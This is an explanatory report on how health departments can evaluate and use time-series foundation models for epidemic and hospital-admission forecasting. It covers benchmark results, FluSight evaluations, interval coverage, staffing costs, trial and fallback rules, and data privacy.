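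The tests also covered different seasons. Panja and colleagues forecast influenza over a quiet summer, when a model does well by predicting that little will happen. Jafari and colleagues' test included winters, when a model has to anticipate turning points, and they used squared errors, which give extra weight to large misses at the peak.

Nobody has yet published a test of Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3 against a carefully trained PatchTST on the same winters. Until someone does, the two studies support different choices for different users. An agency with twenty years of regional data and staff who can train a network has good reason to do so. The department's three years of admissions data are too few to repeat Jafari and colleagues' PatchTST result, so a zero-shot model remains a sensible candidate.

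### Hand, foot and mouth disease, and three further tests

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of time series foundation models*, compared ARIMA with two versions of TimesFM and three of Moirai. They used the TimesFM and Moirai models zero-shot, with contexts of 50 and 100 weeks. They forecast weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease, a childhood infection, in Korea, Singapore and a children's hospital in Chongqing, China, and tested the forecasts on the last 100 weeks of each series.

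| Horizon and model | Korea | Singapore | Chongqing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week, ARIMA | 4.3 | 79.3 | 50.1 |
| 1 week, TimesFM | 4.3 | 81.3 | 47.9 |
| 5 weeks, ARIMA | 7.8 | 122.2 | 174.6 |
| 5 weeks, TimesFM | 6.3 | 122.0 | 135.4 |
| 10 weeks, ARIMA | 9.0 | 189.1 | 190.9 |
| 10 weeks, TimesFM | 10.4 | 182.6 | 196.6 |

*Mean absolute error in weekly cases; lower is better. TimesFM is the 500-million-parameter version with a context of 100 weeks.*

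This version of TimesFM was about as good as ARIMA one week ahead and clearly better five weeks ahead in two of the three places. Ten weeks ahead, it did worse than ARIMA in those same two places. Wang and colleagues describe the ten-week forecasts more positively because they highlight a different model, the smaller TimesFM with a context of 50 weeks. Testing five models with two context lengths gave foundation models ten chances to beat ARIMA, but a user would have had to know in advance which of the ten to pick.

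The ARIMA models had no seasonal terms, so they could not use the disease's yearly pattern. This omission hardly matters one week ahead but puts ARIMA at a disadvantage at longer horizons. Given that disadvantage, its competitive results five and ten weeks ahead are rather good.

Doubling the context from 50 to 100 weeks raised the smaller TimesFM's ten-week forecast error by 52% in Chongqing and 25% in Korea, but by 3% in Singapore. The longer contexts in Chongqing and Korea reached further back into the pandemic years, whereas Singapore's data end in 2018. The pandemic may explain why the longer contexts made forecasts worse, although Moirai's errors did not follow the same pattern.

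TimesFM made a different kind of error in Hu and colleagues' comparison. On CDC's weekly admissions, it ranked third of eight models by mean absolute error, with 4.6, but last by root mean squared error, with 16.4. A gap that wide means that most forecasts were good and a few were extremely bad. If a share $p$ of forecasts had errors of equal size and the rest had none, then

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}},$$

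so a ratio of 3.5 corresponds to about 8% of forecasts causing all of the error. The cause could be the model, the data or the software around it. Hu and colleagues were presenting a competing model, which ranked first on both measures, so they had little reason to track down the fault. A department that automates its forecasts should have someone review any value far outside the historical range before it reaches the hospitals. Clipping such values automatically would be a mistake, because a new outbreak can also exceed that range.

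*Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics*, a workshop paper, tested foundation models on eleven datasets covering three diseases. TimeGPT and TiRex generalised best. Panja and colleagues' benchmark included neither model, so the two results do not conflict. Together they suggest that no single foundation model is reliably best for epidemics, as the general benchmarks would also lead one to expect.

Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues, in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, compared TimeGPT, TimesFM, Chronos, Lag-Llama and TabPFN-TS on diseases including influenza-like illness, chickenpox, dengue and respiratory syncytial virus. They used the models to forecast the next four weeks, the next several seasons and the date of the next peak. They report good accuracy on all three tasks, with reliable estimates of peak timing months in advance.

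Kalahasti and colleagues have varied their claim that foundation models outperform established methods. *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation*, a preprint of the study, says that foundation models "possibly" outperform traditional models where data are limited. Another of their abstracts claims an advantage over "standard implementations" of established models. Both claims are more cautious than saying that foundation models beat epidemiological models in general. Many small departments would use a standard implementation, but an experienced modelling team could do better.

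### Could the models have seen the test data?

All of these studies test on past data, most of which are public. Panja and colleagues' forty datasets all end by May 2024, before Chronos-2's release in October 2025, so the model's training data could include any of them. Training on related series could also have leaked information about the test data, because more than half the datasets cover COVID-19, whose waves reached many countries at similar times. According to Wang and colleagues, Moirai's training collection includes COVID-19 series.

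Leakage cannot explain why Chronos ranked below models trained from scratch in Jafari and colleagues' comparison. The influenza data are public, so Chronos might have seen them in pretraining, but that would have improved its results. Its accuracy on data it had not seen could be worse.

The hand, foot and mouth study offers a rare check on whether TimesFM's advantage came from having the test data in its pretraining data. The Korean and Singaporean data are public, while the Chongqing hospital releases its data only on request. If leakage explained the advantage, it should have been largest on the public data. Five weeks ahead, TimesFM's error was 22% below ARIMA's in Chongqing, 20% below in Korea and almost the same as ARIMA's in Singapore. Three series are a small sample, but the gain in Chongqing is hard to attribute to direct leakage.

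Nixtla does not disclose TimeGPT's training datasets, so TimeGPT's good result on the eleven datasets is weaker evidence than the same result would be for an open model. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFN-TS, which was not pretrained on any time series and so cannot have memorised an epidemic curve. This makes it a good choice for Kalahasti and colleagues' most ambitious use of forecasts. Models trained only on simulated outbreaks, such as *Mantis* (2025), cannot have memorised a real epidemic curve either.

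### Forecasts of what would have happened without a policy

Kalahasti and colleagues estimated the effects of two policies: the tighter restrictions that Italy imposed during the surge of the Alpha variant in 2021, and the 2023 campaign to immunise infants in Paris against RSV. The method is to give the model only data from before the policy, forecast the following weeks and treat the forecast as what would have happened without it. If $y_t$ is the number of cases that occurred in week $t$ and $\hat y_t^{\,0}$ the forecast, the estimated share of cases prevented is

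$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_t y_t}{\sum_t \hat y_t^{\,0}}.$$

Suppose the model forecasts 1,000 infant admissions over the winter without immunisation, and hospitals admit 600 with it. The estimated effect of immunisation is then a 40% reduction in admissions. But if the 90% interval for the forecast total runs from 700 to 1,400, the estimated reduction ranges from 14% to 57%. Any error in the forecast carries over into the estimated effect, and nobody can check the forecast against actual admissions because infants were immunised that winter.

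The method assumes that nothing else changed when the policy began, but RSV seasons differ in severity, and the years after the pandemic were unusual. CIDRAP's *Universal nirsevimab slashes RSV infant hospitalizations, study suggests* describes a study of a programme that used the antibody nirsevimab to protect infants. Compared with earlier seasons, excluding two pandemic years, RSV admissions for lower respiratory infections were 86% lower in the programme's first season and 55% lower in its second. The antibody probably did not become that much less effective in a year. Differences in coverage or in the severity of the season may account for much of the gap, and a forecast from past seasons would also have difficulty separating them from the antibody's effect.

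Restrictions are harder to evaluate than immunisation because governments impose them in response to rising cases. Many waves slow down even without new rules, as people become more careful or immune. If the forecast rises for too long, a decline that was coming anyway will look like an effect of the restrictions, and if it falls too early, it will hide a real effect. Governments also announce restrictions in advance, and if people respond to the announcement, part of the effect is already in the data that the model uses for its forecast.

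It is also unclear which policy the forecast assumes. *World models for epidemiology (2026)* notes that identical histories can lead to different futures under different interventions. A forecasting model given only the history has to produce the same forecast for all of them. If it was trained on real epidemics, it learned what usually follows a surge, including the restrictions that governments usually impose. Its forecast is then closer to what happens under a typical response than to what happens without one. TabPFN-TS was not trained on past epidemics, but Italy already had restrictions before it tightened them. Its forecast can at best represent the old rules continuing, so the method can estimate the effect of the tightening but not of restrictions as a whole.

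Covariates can help if the policy could not have affected them. For the RSV campaign, admissions of older children who were not eligible for the antibody would show whether the season was severe. They are an imperfect control, because immunised infants may also pass on fewer infections. Road traffic would be a bad covariate for evaluating a lockdown, because the lockdown reduces traffic. A model given the actual traffic figures would forecast fewer cases, so the estimated effect would omit the part that came from people staying at home.

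Kalahasti and colleagues checked their method on simulated epidemics, where the true effect is known, and report that one of TabPFN-TS's estimates matched an independent epidemiological study. Both checks are useful, but a simulation contains only the complications its designers put in, and agreement in one case could be luck. A health department can add a placebo test by pretending that a policy began in a year when nothing changed. If the method finds "effects" of up to 30% in such years, an estimate of 40% for the real policy is weak evidence. Three winters of data provide very few placebo years, but regions without the policy can provide more.

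The alternative is a mechanistic model, which describes infection, immunity and hospital admission with equations. *Modelling the impact of nirsevimab administration (2024)*, from the Institut Pasteur, fitted such a model to French hospital, virological and serological data. Researchers can switch off immunisation in a mechanistic model and run the same season again. This defines "without the policy" explicitly and accounts for infants who escape infection remaining susceptible. But it takes far more data and expert work than a zero-shot forecast, and the answer depends on the equations being right. A foundation model can provide a quick second estimate, and a large disagreement between the two would be a reason to examine the assumptions of both.

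## Judging whether disease forecasts are reliable enough to act on

A department that plans beds from a forecast needs stronger evidence than backtests, which developers run after they know the outcome. It needs evidence from forecasts recorded before the outcome occurred. For influenza in the United States, most of that evidence comes from FluSight, which CDC has run since the 2013–14 season. FluSight is a *forecast hub*, a project that collects forecasts of the same numbers in the same format from many teams so anyone can compare them.

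### The hub format

In the 2024–25 season, teams forecast weekly hospital admissions one, two and three weeks ahead for 53 regions: the United States as a whole, the fifty states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Each forecast had 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99% (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*), so a full weekly submission contained 3,657 numbers.

CDC scores the submissions by WIS and coverage, and adds two forecasts of its own for comparison. One is a baseline whose median is the latest count. According to *Mantis*, the COVID-19 hub's version of this baseline gets its intervals by collecting every past weekly change together with its negative, then drawing changes at random and adding them to the latest count, 100,000 times. If admissions are 100 now, one path might add 10 and then subtract 20, ending at 90. The baseline never predicts a rise or a fall,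 so a model that can't beat it provides no useful information beyond the latest count. A model's relative WIS is its WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

The other is an ensemble that takes the median of the eligible models' submitted values at each quantile level. CDC uses the ensemble for its public forecasts.

### How many models beat the baseline

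Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22 and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The 23 and 18 include the baseline itself, and the 6 and 12 include the ensemble. The table's counts exclude both the baseline and the ensemble. Its last row comes from CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

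| Season | Teams' models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's rank | Ensemble's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 2nd | 86% |
| 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 5th | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 2nd | Above 90% |

In 2021–22, three-quarters of the teams scored no better than a baseline forecast based on the latest count. The teams were specialists, but they had little past data because laboratory-confirmed admissions were a new target. Results have improved since then, but a new model still has a substantial chance of scoring worse than this baseline.

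The ensemble's ranking for 2024–25 depends on the scale used for scoring. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* ranks it 20th of 42 by total WIS on raw admissions, a measure that large states dominate. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) score admissions on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors roughly in proportion to the count, and place the ensemble among the top forecasts in all ten seasons, including 2024–25. The logarithmic ranking is more relevant to a department in a small region.

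No type of model was consistently best over the ten seasons. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast more accurately. They may have learned from experience, or the weaker teams may have dropped out.

### Intervals that were too narrow

The ensemble is a strong forecast by WIS, but its intervals have often been too narrow. Mathis and colleagues give the coverage of its 95% intervals over all states and weeks, and in the worst single week:

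| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, whole season | 89% | 86% | 85% | 83% |
| 2022–23, whole season | 86% | 82% | 79% | 78% |
| 2021–22, worst week | 75% | – | – | 62% |
| 2022–23, worst week | 29% | – | – | 15% |

The seasonal coverage figures are too low, and they don't show the weeks when the intervals failed nearly everywhere. Coverage improved in 2023–24 and then got worse again. *Generative diffusion models* reports that the ensemble's 90% intervals contained 86% of outcomes that season and 76% the next. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that most models missed the 95% coverage target in 2024–25 and suggests that most teams set their extreme quantiles too close together.

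The ensemble's problem comes partly from how it combines forecasts. Suppose one model's interval is 80 to 120 admissions and another's is 180 to 220. Averaging the ends gives 130 to 170, which is no wider than either interval and overlaps neither. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities instead, so its interval runs from about 80 to 220 and reflects the disagreement. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compared linear pools with the median ensemble on two seasons of influenza admissions. The linear pools' 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, against 81% for the median ensemble, and their WIS was 9% lower. Their 50% intervals were somewhat too wide, containing 57% of outcomes. A linear pool is a good first method to try for a department that combines several foundation models and plans from the upper quantiles.

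Giving more weight to an ensemble's recently successful models can also help. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, the best weighted ensemble for 2023–24 had a WIS 9% lower than the unweighted ensemble's nationally and 6% lower for states, and most weighted versions had better coverage.

### Foundation models in live hubs

These hubs now include foundation models. The European Union's disease control agency, ECDC, uses results from RespiCast, the European hub, for planning. RespiCast lists Chronos-2 for respiratory illness, used zero-shot with all countries forecast together, and TabPFN-TS for COVID-19 (ECDC's *Community*). A developer of Chronos-2 submits its forecasts, using the same set-up that Ansari and colleagues found more accurate than the hub's ensemble at longer horizons. They recommend adding Chronos-2 to existing ensembles rather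 than replacing mechanistic models with it.

In the United States, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 53 forecasts from 43 groups in early December 2026, up from 37 forecasts from 29 groups in February. One new entry, ACCIDDA-Chromantis, appears from its name to combine Chronos and Mantis, but CDC's list doesn't describe the models. Neither hub's list includes scores, so these entries show only that teams consider foundation models worth submitting.

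InfluPaint, a generative model built for influenza, shows why live scores matter. *Generative diffusion models* ranks it 5th of 32 in 2023–24 and 8th of 42 in 2024–25, ahead of CDC's ensemble in both seasons. But its developers generated those forecasts retrospectively, and the ranks are for the model "under optimal conditions". When the team submitted InfluPaint forecasts live in 2022–23, their relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. The season was different and the model may have improved since, so the gap isn't all due to hindsight. Still, a health department that had seen only the retrospective ranks would have expected much better forecasts than the team submitted live.

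### Mantis: training on simulated outbreaks

General foundation models have few epidemics in their training data. The University of Michigan's Mantis was trained only on simulated epidemics, covering more than 400 million days of diseases that spread between people, through insects or through the environment.

The simulator divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and moves people between them each day. For diseases that spread between people, the number of new infections on day $t$ is a random draw:

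$$\text{new infections}_t \sim \text{Binomial}\left(S_t,\ 1-e^{-\lambda_t}\right), \qquad \lambda_t = \beta_t\, s_t\, m_t\, \frac{I_t+\alpha A_t}{N}.$$

$S_t$ is the number of susceptible people, $I_t$ and $A_t$ are the numbers of infectious people with and without symptoms, and $N$ is the population. The transmission rate $\beta_t$ jumps at random dates, which produces several waves. The factors $s_t$ and $m_t$ account for seasonality and superspreading, and $\alpha$ sets the infectiousness of people without symptoms. In a town of 100,000 with 90,000 susceptible people, 200 infectious people with symptoms, a transmission rate of 0.3 and no other effects, $\lambda_t$ is 0.0006 and the expected number of new infections that day is 54. The simulator then leaves out some cases and reports others late, as happens in real surveillance. Mantis is trained to forecast from these imperfect counts,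 with a context of up to 112 weeks.

| Test data | Mantis, relative WIS | Best other forecast | Mantis, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early COVID-19, US states | 0.63 | 0.61 (CDC ensemble) | 91% |
| Local influenza admissions | 0.86 | 1.00 (seasonal ARIMA) | 92% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.88 | 0.97 (seasonal ARIMA) | 89% |
| Dengue | 0.80 | 1.04 (exponential smoothing) | 90% |
| Scarlet fever | 0.81 | 0.95 (exponential smoothing) | 91% |
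| Hepatitis B | 0.84 | 0.84 (seasonal ARIMA) | 90% |
| Smallpox | 0.84 | 1.04 (seasonal ARIMA) | 87% |

Mantis's most impressive result was on COVID-19, where it performed nearly as well as an ensemble of dozens of expert models and had about the same coverage (the ensemble's was 90%). Where possible, its developers gave it only the data available on each forecast date, and they did not adjust its forecasts by hand. For the other diseases, they compared Mantis only with statistical methods and a small neural network that they ran themselves. On influenza admissions, the best of these only matched the naive baseline, so the test can't show how Mantis would have ranked in FluSight.

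On all seven tasks, between 8% and 13% of outcomes fell outside the 95% interval, when only 5% should have. On most tasks, this was about two to two and a half times the stated rate.

These results come from a backtest. Mantis had no real data to memorise, but its developers knew how COVID-19 had unfolded when they built the simulator, and *Mantis* describes the simulated epidemics as ranging from influenza-like to "COVID-like". The hub teams had to forecast the pandemic without that knowledge. Mantis's developers also tried the original Chronos and another general model, found neither competitive and left both out of the results. Without the scores, readers can't tell how far behind the two models were, and the finding doesn't cover Chronos-2.

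Results from live forecasting would settle much of the question of reliability. Mantis joined a local forecasting hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 season. *Reservoir* (Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg, 2026), the paper on the simulator, reports that health agencies in several countries now use Mantis and that it has done well on 16 diseases, but it gives no scores from the Michigan season.

*Reservoir* also shows that the simulation software, by default, discards outbreaks that die out immediately and replaces them with new ones. If Mantis was trained only on outbreaks that spread, it may overestimate the danger when a region reports its first few cases of a new disease.

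### CAPE: learning hidden disease states

In *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) pretrained their model, CAPE, on simulations that mix twelve population groups in many ways, then trained it further on real records of seven diseases.

Surveillance counts show infections but not how many people are still susceptible or already exposed. CAPE therefore learns a vector for each of the twelve groups, compares it with an encoding of the past counts to estimate that group's state, and uses these estimates in the forecast. The simulations include the true size of every group, so CAPE can learn how case counts change as the susceptible population shrinks. With real data, it has to infer each group's state from the counts alone.

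Liu and colleagues tested CAPE on US records of 17 diseases, forecasting four weeks from the previous 32. Its average squared error was 0.154, 34% lower than the 0.235 of ARIMA, the next best method. Most of that reduction comes from influenza, where ARIMA did very poorly. Over the other 16 diseases, CAPE's lead is only about 4%. For influenza, four other methods had a lower squared error than CAPE, though none had a lower absolute error. The average gain is therefore not a reliable guide to how much CAPE would improve a department's influenza forecasts.

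CAPE also had a lower squared error than zero-shot Chronos-2, Moirai and MOMENT, another general model. It forecast 78% of very high values as high, compared with 64% for Moirai. These detection rates don't measure false alarms, and a model that always forecasts too high would detect every outbreak. CAPE's low squared error makes it unlikely that forecasting too high fully explains its detection rate, but a department would also want to know the false alarm rate before using CAPE to trigger an alert.

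CAPE estimates the uncertainty of a forecast by making it 50 times and measuring the spread. Each run ignores a random selection of the hidden groups, but always keeps the susceptible and infectious groups. The spread had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual error, so it helps to identify the forecasts that deserve less trust. The correlation doesn't establish that the intervals are wide enough, because it would be the same if every spread were ten times smaller. The spread also leaves out the random variation in weekly counts, since the runs differ only in their assumptions about the disease. The department would have to check how often the intervals contain the actual count, and probably widen them.

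### Simulated, real or general training data

CAPE's experiments include the most direct comparison of real and simulated pretraining. On six diseases, pretraining a simple version of the model reduced the average error by 46% when it used real epidemics and by 47% when it used simple simulations. For influenza, neither made much difference. CAPE trained only on simulations had an average error of 0.161 on the 17 diseases, and additional training on real records reduced that error by just 4%.

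Variety in the pretraining data seems to matter more than similarity to the test disease. Liu and colleagues sorted the 17 diseases into four groups by the shape of their epidemics and pretrained on equal amounts of data. Pretraining on the same group as the test disease gave an error of 0.338, on the other groups 0.324, and on all four groups 0.309. They conclude that a model can learn general mechanisms of epidemic growth and decay from unrelated diseases.

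*Mantis* reports a much larger effect. Training the same network only on real COVID-19 data more than tripled its error. But the real data covered a few months of one new disease, so the experiment mainly confirms that a large network needs a lot of data.

For diseases with a long record, training on real data from related sources has produced the best result in live forecasting. Flusion, the only model that beat CDC's ensemble in 2023–24, learned from older influenza data sources as well as the short series of hospital admissions (*Flusion* (2024)). Simulations are most useful for new diseases, which have no such record. General foundation models need neither related disease data nor simulations, so a health department can start using one this week.

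### The weeks before a peak

Forecasts matter most while admissions are rising, because the department still has time to open beds, but they are also hardest to make then. Suppose the region has 100 admissions this week, and the data are consistent with growth of 20% or 40% a week. Four weeks later, that means 207 or 384 admissions, a difference of 177. After the peak, if admissions are falling from 100 by either 20% or 40% a week, there will be 41 or 13 four weeks later, a difference of 28. Before the peak, the forecast also depends on when growth will stop, and the counts so far may contain no sign of that.

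FluSight's worst weeks fit this pattern. In 2022–23, one-week-ahead coverage was lowest in late November, as admissions rose towards their December peak. In 2023–24, it was lowest in the peak week. That season, the ensemble's 50% interval also missed the national rise in November and the decline in January.

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to study outbreaks separately from the quiet periods between them. They cut long surveillance records into 10,799 single outbreaks of 13 diseases and had eleven models forecast each one as it developed. Most of the outbreaks rise steeply and decline more slowly. The researchers suggest that this shape and the initial lack of data make the early phase of a new outbreak less predictable.

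| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

*WIS divided by the actual count, averaged over whole outbreaks; lower is better.*

The statistical methods lose accuracy quickly as they forecast further ahead, but exponential smoothing was the best model before an outbreak's peak, and the transformer was best after it. The result before the peak is stronger than it looks because exponential smoothing was fitted only to the current outbreak, sometimes to just eight weeks of data, while the neural networks had trained on thousands of other outbreaks. Adiga and colleagues assigned outbreaks to training and testing at random, so the networks' training data could include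 a neighbouring state's epidemic from the same winter.

Adiga and colleagues' benchmark is easier than real forecasting in one respect, because they used the complete curve to find where each outbreak began and ended. A health department in October doesn't yet know whether a small rise is an outbreak. The benchmark also didn't include any foundation models, but a department can run the same comparison on its own candidate models. Exponential smoothing is worth including among them for the autumn.

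### A staffing decision

Suppose in December the model's median forecast for next week is 100 admissions and its 90% quantile is 130. Patients stay five days on average, so 130 admissions a week occupy about 130 × 5/7 = 93 beds. The department staffs 93 beds and expects to run short one week in ten.

Now suppose that the median is right but the 90% quantile should have been 170. If 165 patients arrive, they need 118 beds, 25 more than the department has staffed. With the correct quantile, the department would have staffed 121 beds and had three to spare.

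To see whether the extra beds are worth paying for, the department has to compare the cost of a missing bed, $c_m$, with that of an idle one, $c_i$. The cheapest plan over many weeks staffs for the quantile

$$\tau = \frac{c_m}{c_m+c_i}.$$

If an idle staffed bed costs $2,000 a week and a missing one costs $18,000 in transfers, overtime and postponed operations, $\tau$ is 90%. The table assumes that admissions follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and a 90% quantile of 170, which has a longer tail above the median than below it.

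| Admissions planned for | Staffed beds | Chance of a shortage | Average beds missing | Average beds idle | Average weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (model's quantile) | 93 | 26% | 7.7 | 22.8 | $184,000 |
| 170 (correct quantile) | 121 | 10% | 2.9 | 46.5 | $145,000 |

The narrow quantile leaves half as many beds idle, but it raises the chance of a shortage from one week in ten to one in four and costs about $40,000 more a week. Checking the model's average error would not have revealed the problem, because its median was right.

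The department also cannot count on borrowing staff from its neighbours, who will have none to lend if most regions get more patients than they planned for in the same week. Forecasts can miss in most places at once. In the worst week of 2022–23, FluSight's four-week-ahead 95% intervals missed in about 44 of 52 states and territories.

### One season without acting on the forecasts

Before relying on a model, the department should run it for a full winter alongside its existing planning. Each week, staff save the forecast, the data file behind it and the number of beds they would have opened based on it, but continue to plan actual beds as before. At the end of the season, they can calculate how often each plan would have left too few beds, and at what cost.

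The department also needs outside forecasts for comparison. MADMC's *Comparative guide to influenza modeling tools* (2026) lists three free sources: FluSight, RespiLens and Flu MetroCast. Forecasts from RespiLens and Flu MetroCast extend up to three weeks ahead. RespiLens also shows the expected timing of the peak, and Flu MetroCast covers some metropolitan areas. If CDC's ensemble does better for the region than the department's own model, the department can use the ensemble instead.

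A health department should keep the forecasting model fixed during the trial. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, describe how their group at Carnegie Mellon changed its influenza model three times between November and January. The changes may well have improved the forecasts, but the season's score doesn't measure the accuracy of any single version. To try an improvement, the department can run the new version alongside the old one and score both.

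One winter is too short to show that a model is reliable, though it can reveal a bad one. If a model's 90% quantile is correct, the observed value should exceed it in two or three of 25 winter weeks. If the weeks were independent, six or more exceedances would occur only about 3% of the time, so the department might decide in advance to reject any model with that many. But a model as poor as the one in the staffing example, with a 26% chance of a shortage each week, would still pass this test in about one winter in three.

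### Coverage by phase

Shemetov and Weber divide each state's season into increasing, peak and decreasing phases. The peak phase runs from the first to the last week with at least half of the season's highest count. Their model did well in the increasing and decreasing phases, and most of its error came in the peak phase. Errors in raw admissions are bound to be largest when admissions are highest, so the department should track coverage in each phase as well as WIS.

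This definition works only after the season, when the highest count is known. For a weekly check, the department can use half of last winter's peak as the threshold and note whether admissions rose or fell over the previous two weeks. It should record the phase on the day it makes the forecast. Otherwise, a forecast made during the rising phase for what turns out to be the peak week could go in either group.

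### A fallback and a rule for suspending the model

The department needs a second forecast that is ready whenever the first one fails. It should be simple and fail for different reasons than the first. Shemetov and Weber's group had a fallback that combined a straight line through the last four weeks with the range of counts seen at the same time of year in past seasons, and it did surprisingly well on influenza. For COVID-19, however, their early forecasts relied naively on past seasons and greatly overestimated admissions in states that had no winter wave. The department should therefore choose a fallback for each disease and score it every week, so that it knows how accurate the fallback is before needing it.

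Someone should also decide before the season what would make them stop using the model, because in the middle of an outbreak there will always be a reason to wait another week. One possible rule is to switch to the fallback if admissions exceed the 90% quantile in three of the last six weeks. If the quantile is correct and weeks are independent, this would happen by chance in about one winter in eight. If admissions had started exceeding the quantile in half of all weeks, the rule would trigger the switch within six weeks about two-thirds of the time. Weeks above the quantile tend to come in runs, so both false and real alarms will be more frequent than this. A false alarm does little harm if the fallback is decent.

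Bad data are another reason to suspend a forecast. CDC warns that low reporting can make its forecasts less valid, and lists the places where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week. In early December 2026 that list included 33 states, so suspending forecasts below 80% would have stopped them in most of the country. It would be better to compare each week's reporting with the region's usual level, and to suspend only after an unusual drop. The department should also suspend the model when a reporting rule changes, as in the spring of 2024, when mandatory reporting of influenza admissions paused for six months.

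The department can require several weeks of acceptable forecasts before it uses a suspended model again. The model therefore has to keep running during the suspension, without planners seeing its forecasts.

### Sending patient data to a paid service

A forecasting service needs only the weekly counts. The department should never send names, dates of birth or individual admission records, and it can replace the region's name with an arbitrary code. A weekly total for a large region then reveals very little about any patient.

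Small counts can identify people. If a town reports one admission for a rare disease, neighbours may know who it was, and replacing the town's name with a code doesn't help much if people can work out the location from the other series. Leaving the town out may not help either. If the health department sends a county total of 14 and the other towns' counts add up to 13, anyone with the file can work out the missing count. The safest approach is to combine small areas before sending anything, and to check that no combination of totals reveals a small count. Covariates need the same check, since the number of admissions at a single nursing home can identify people just as easily.

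Combining areas is not always possible, because a hospital may need forecasts for its own ward. Dudley and colleagues note that data-sharing agreements and privacy protections often restrict data on small populations. In those cases the department should use a model that runs on its own computers, such as Chronos-2 or Mantis.

If the department uses a paid service, the contract should state how long the company keeps the data, who can see them, in which country it stores them and whether it may train its models on them. A separate clause should cover fine-tuned models, because a model fine-tuned on the department's counts can remain on the company's servers after the uploaded file is deleted. Before the first upload, the department's privacy officer should approve the exact file that the software will send, including column names and any notes, rather than a general description.
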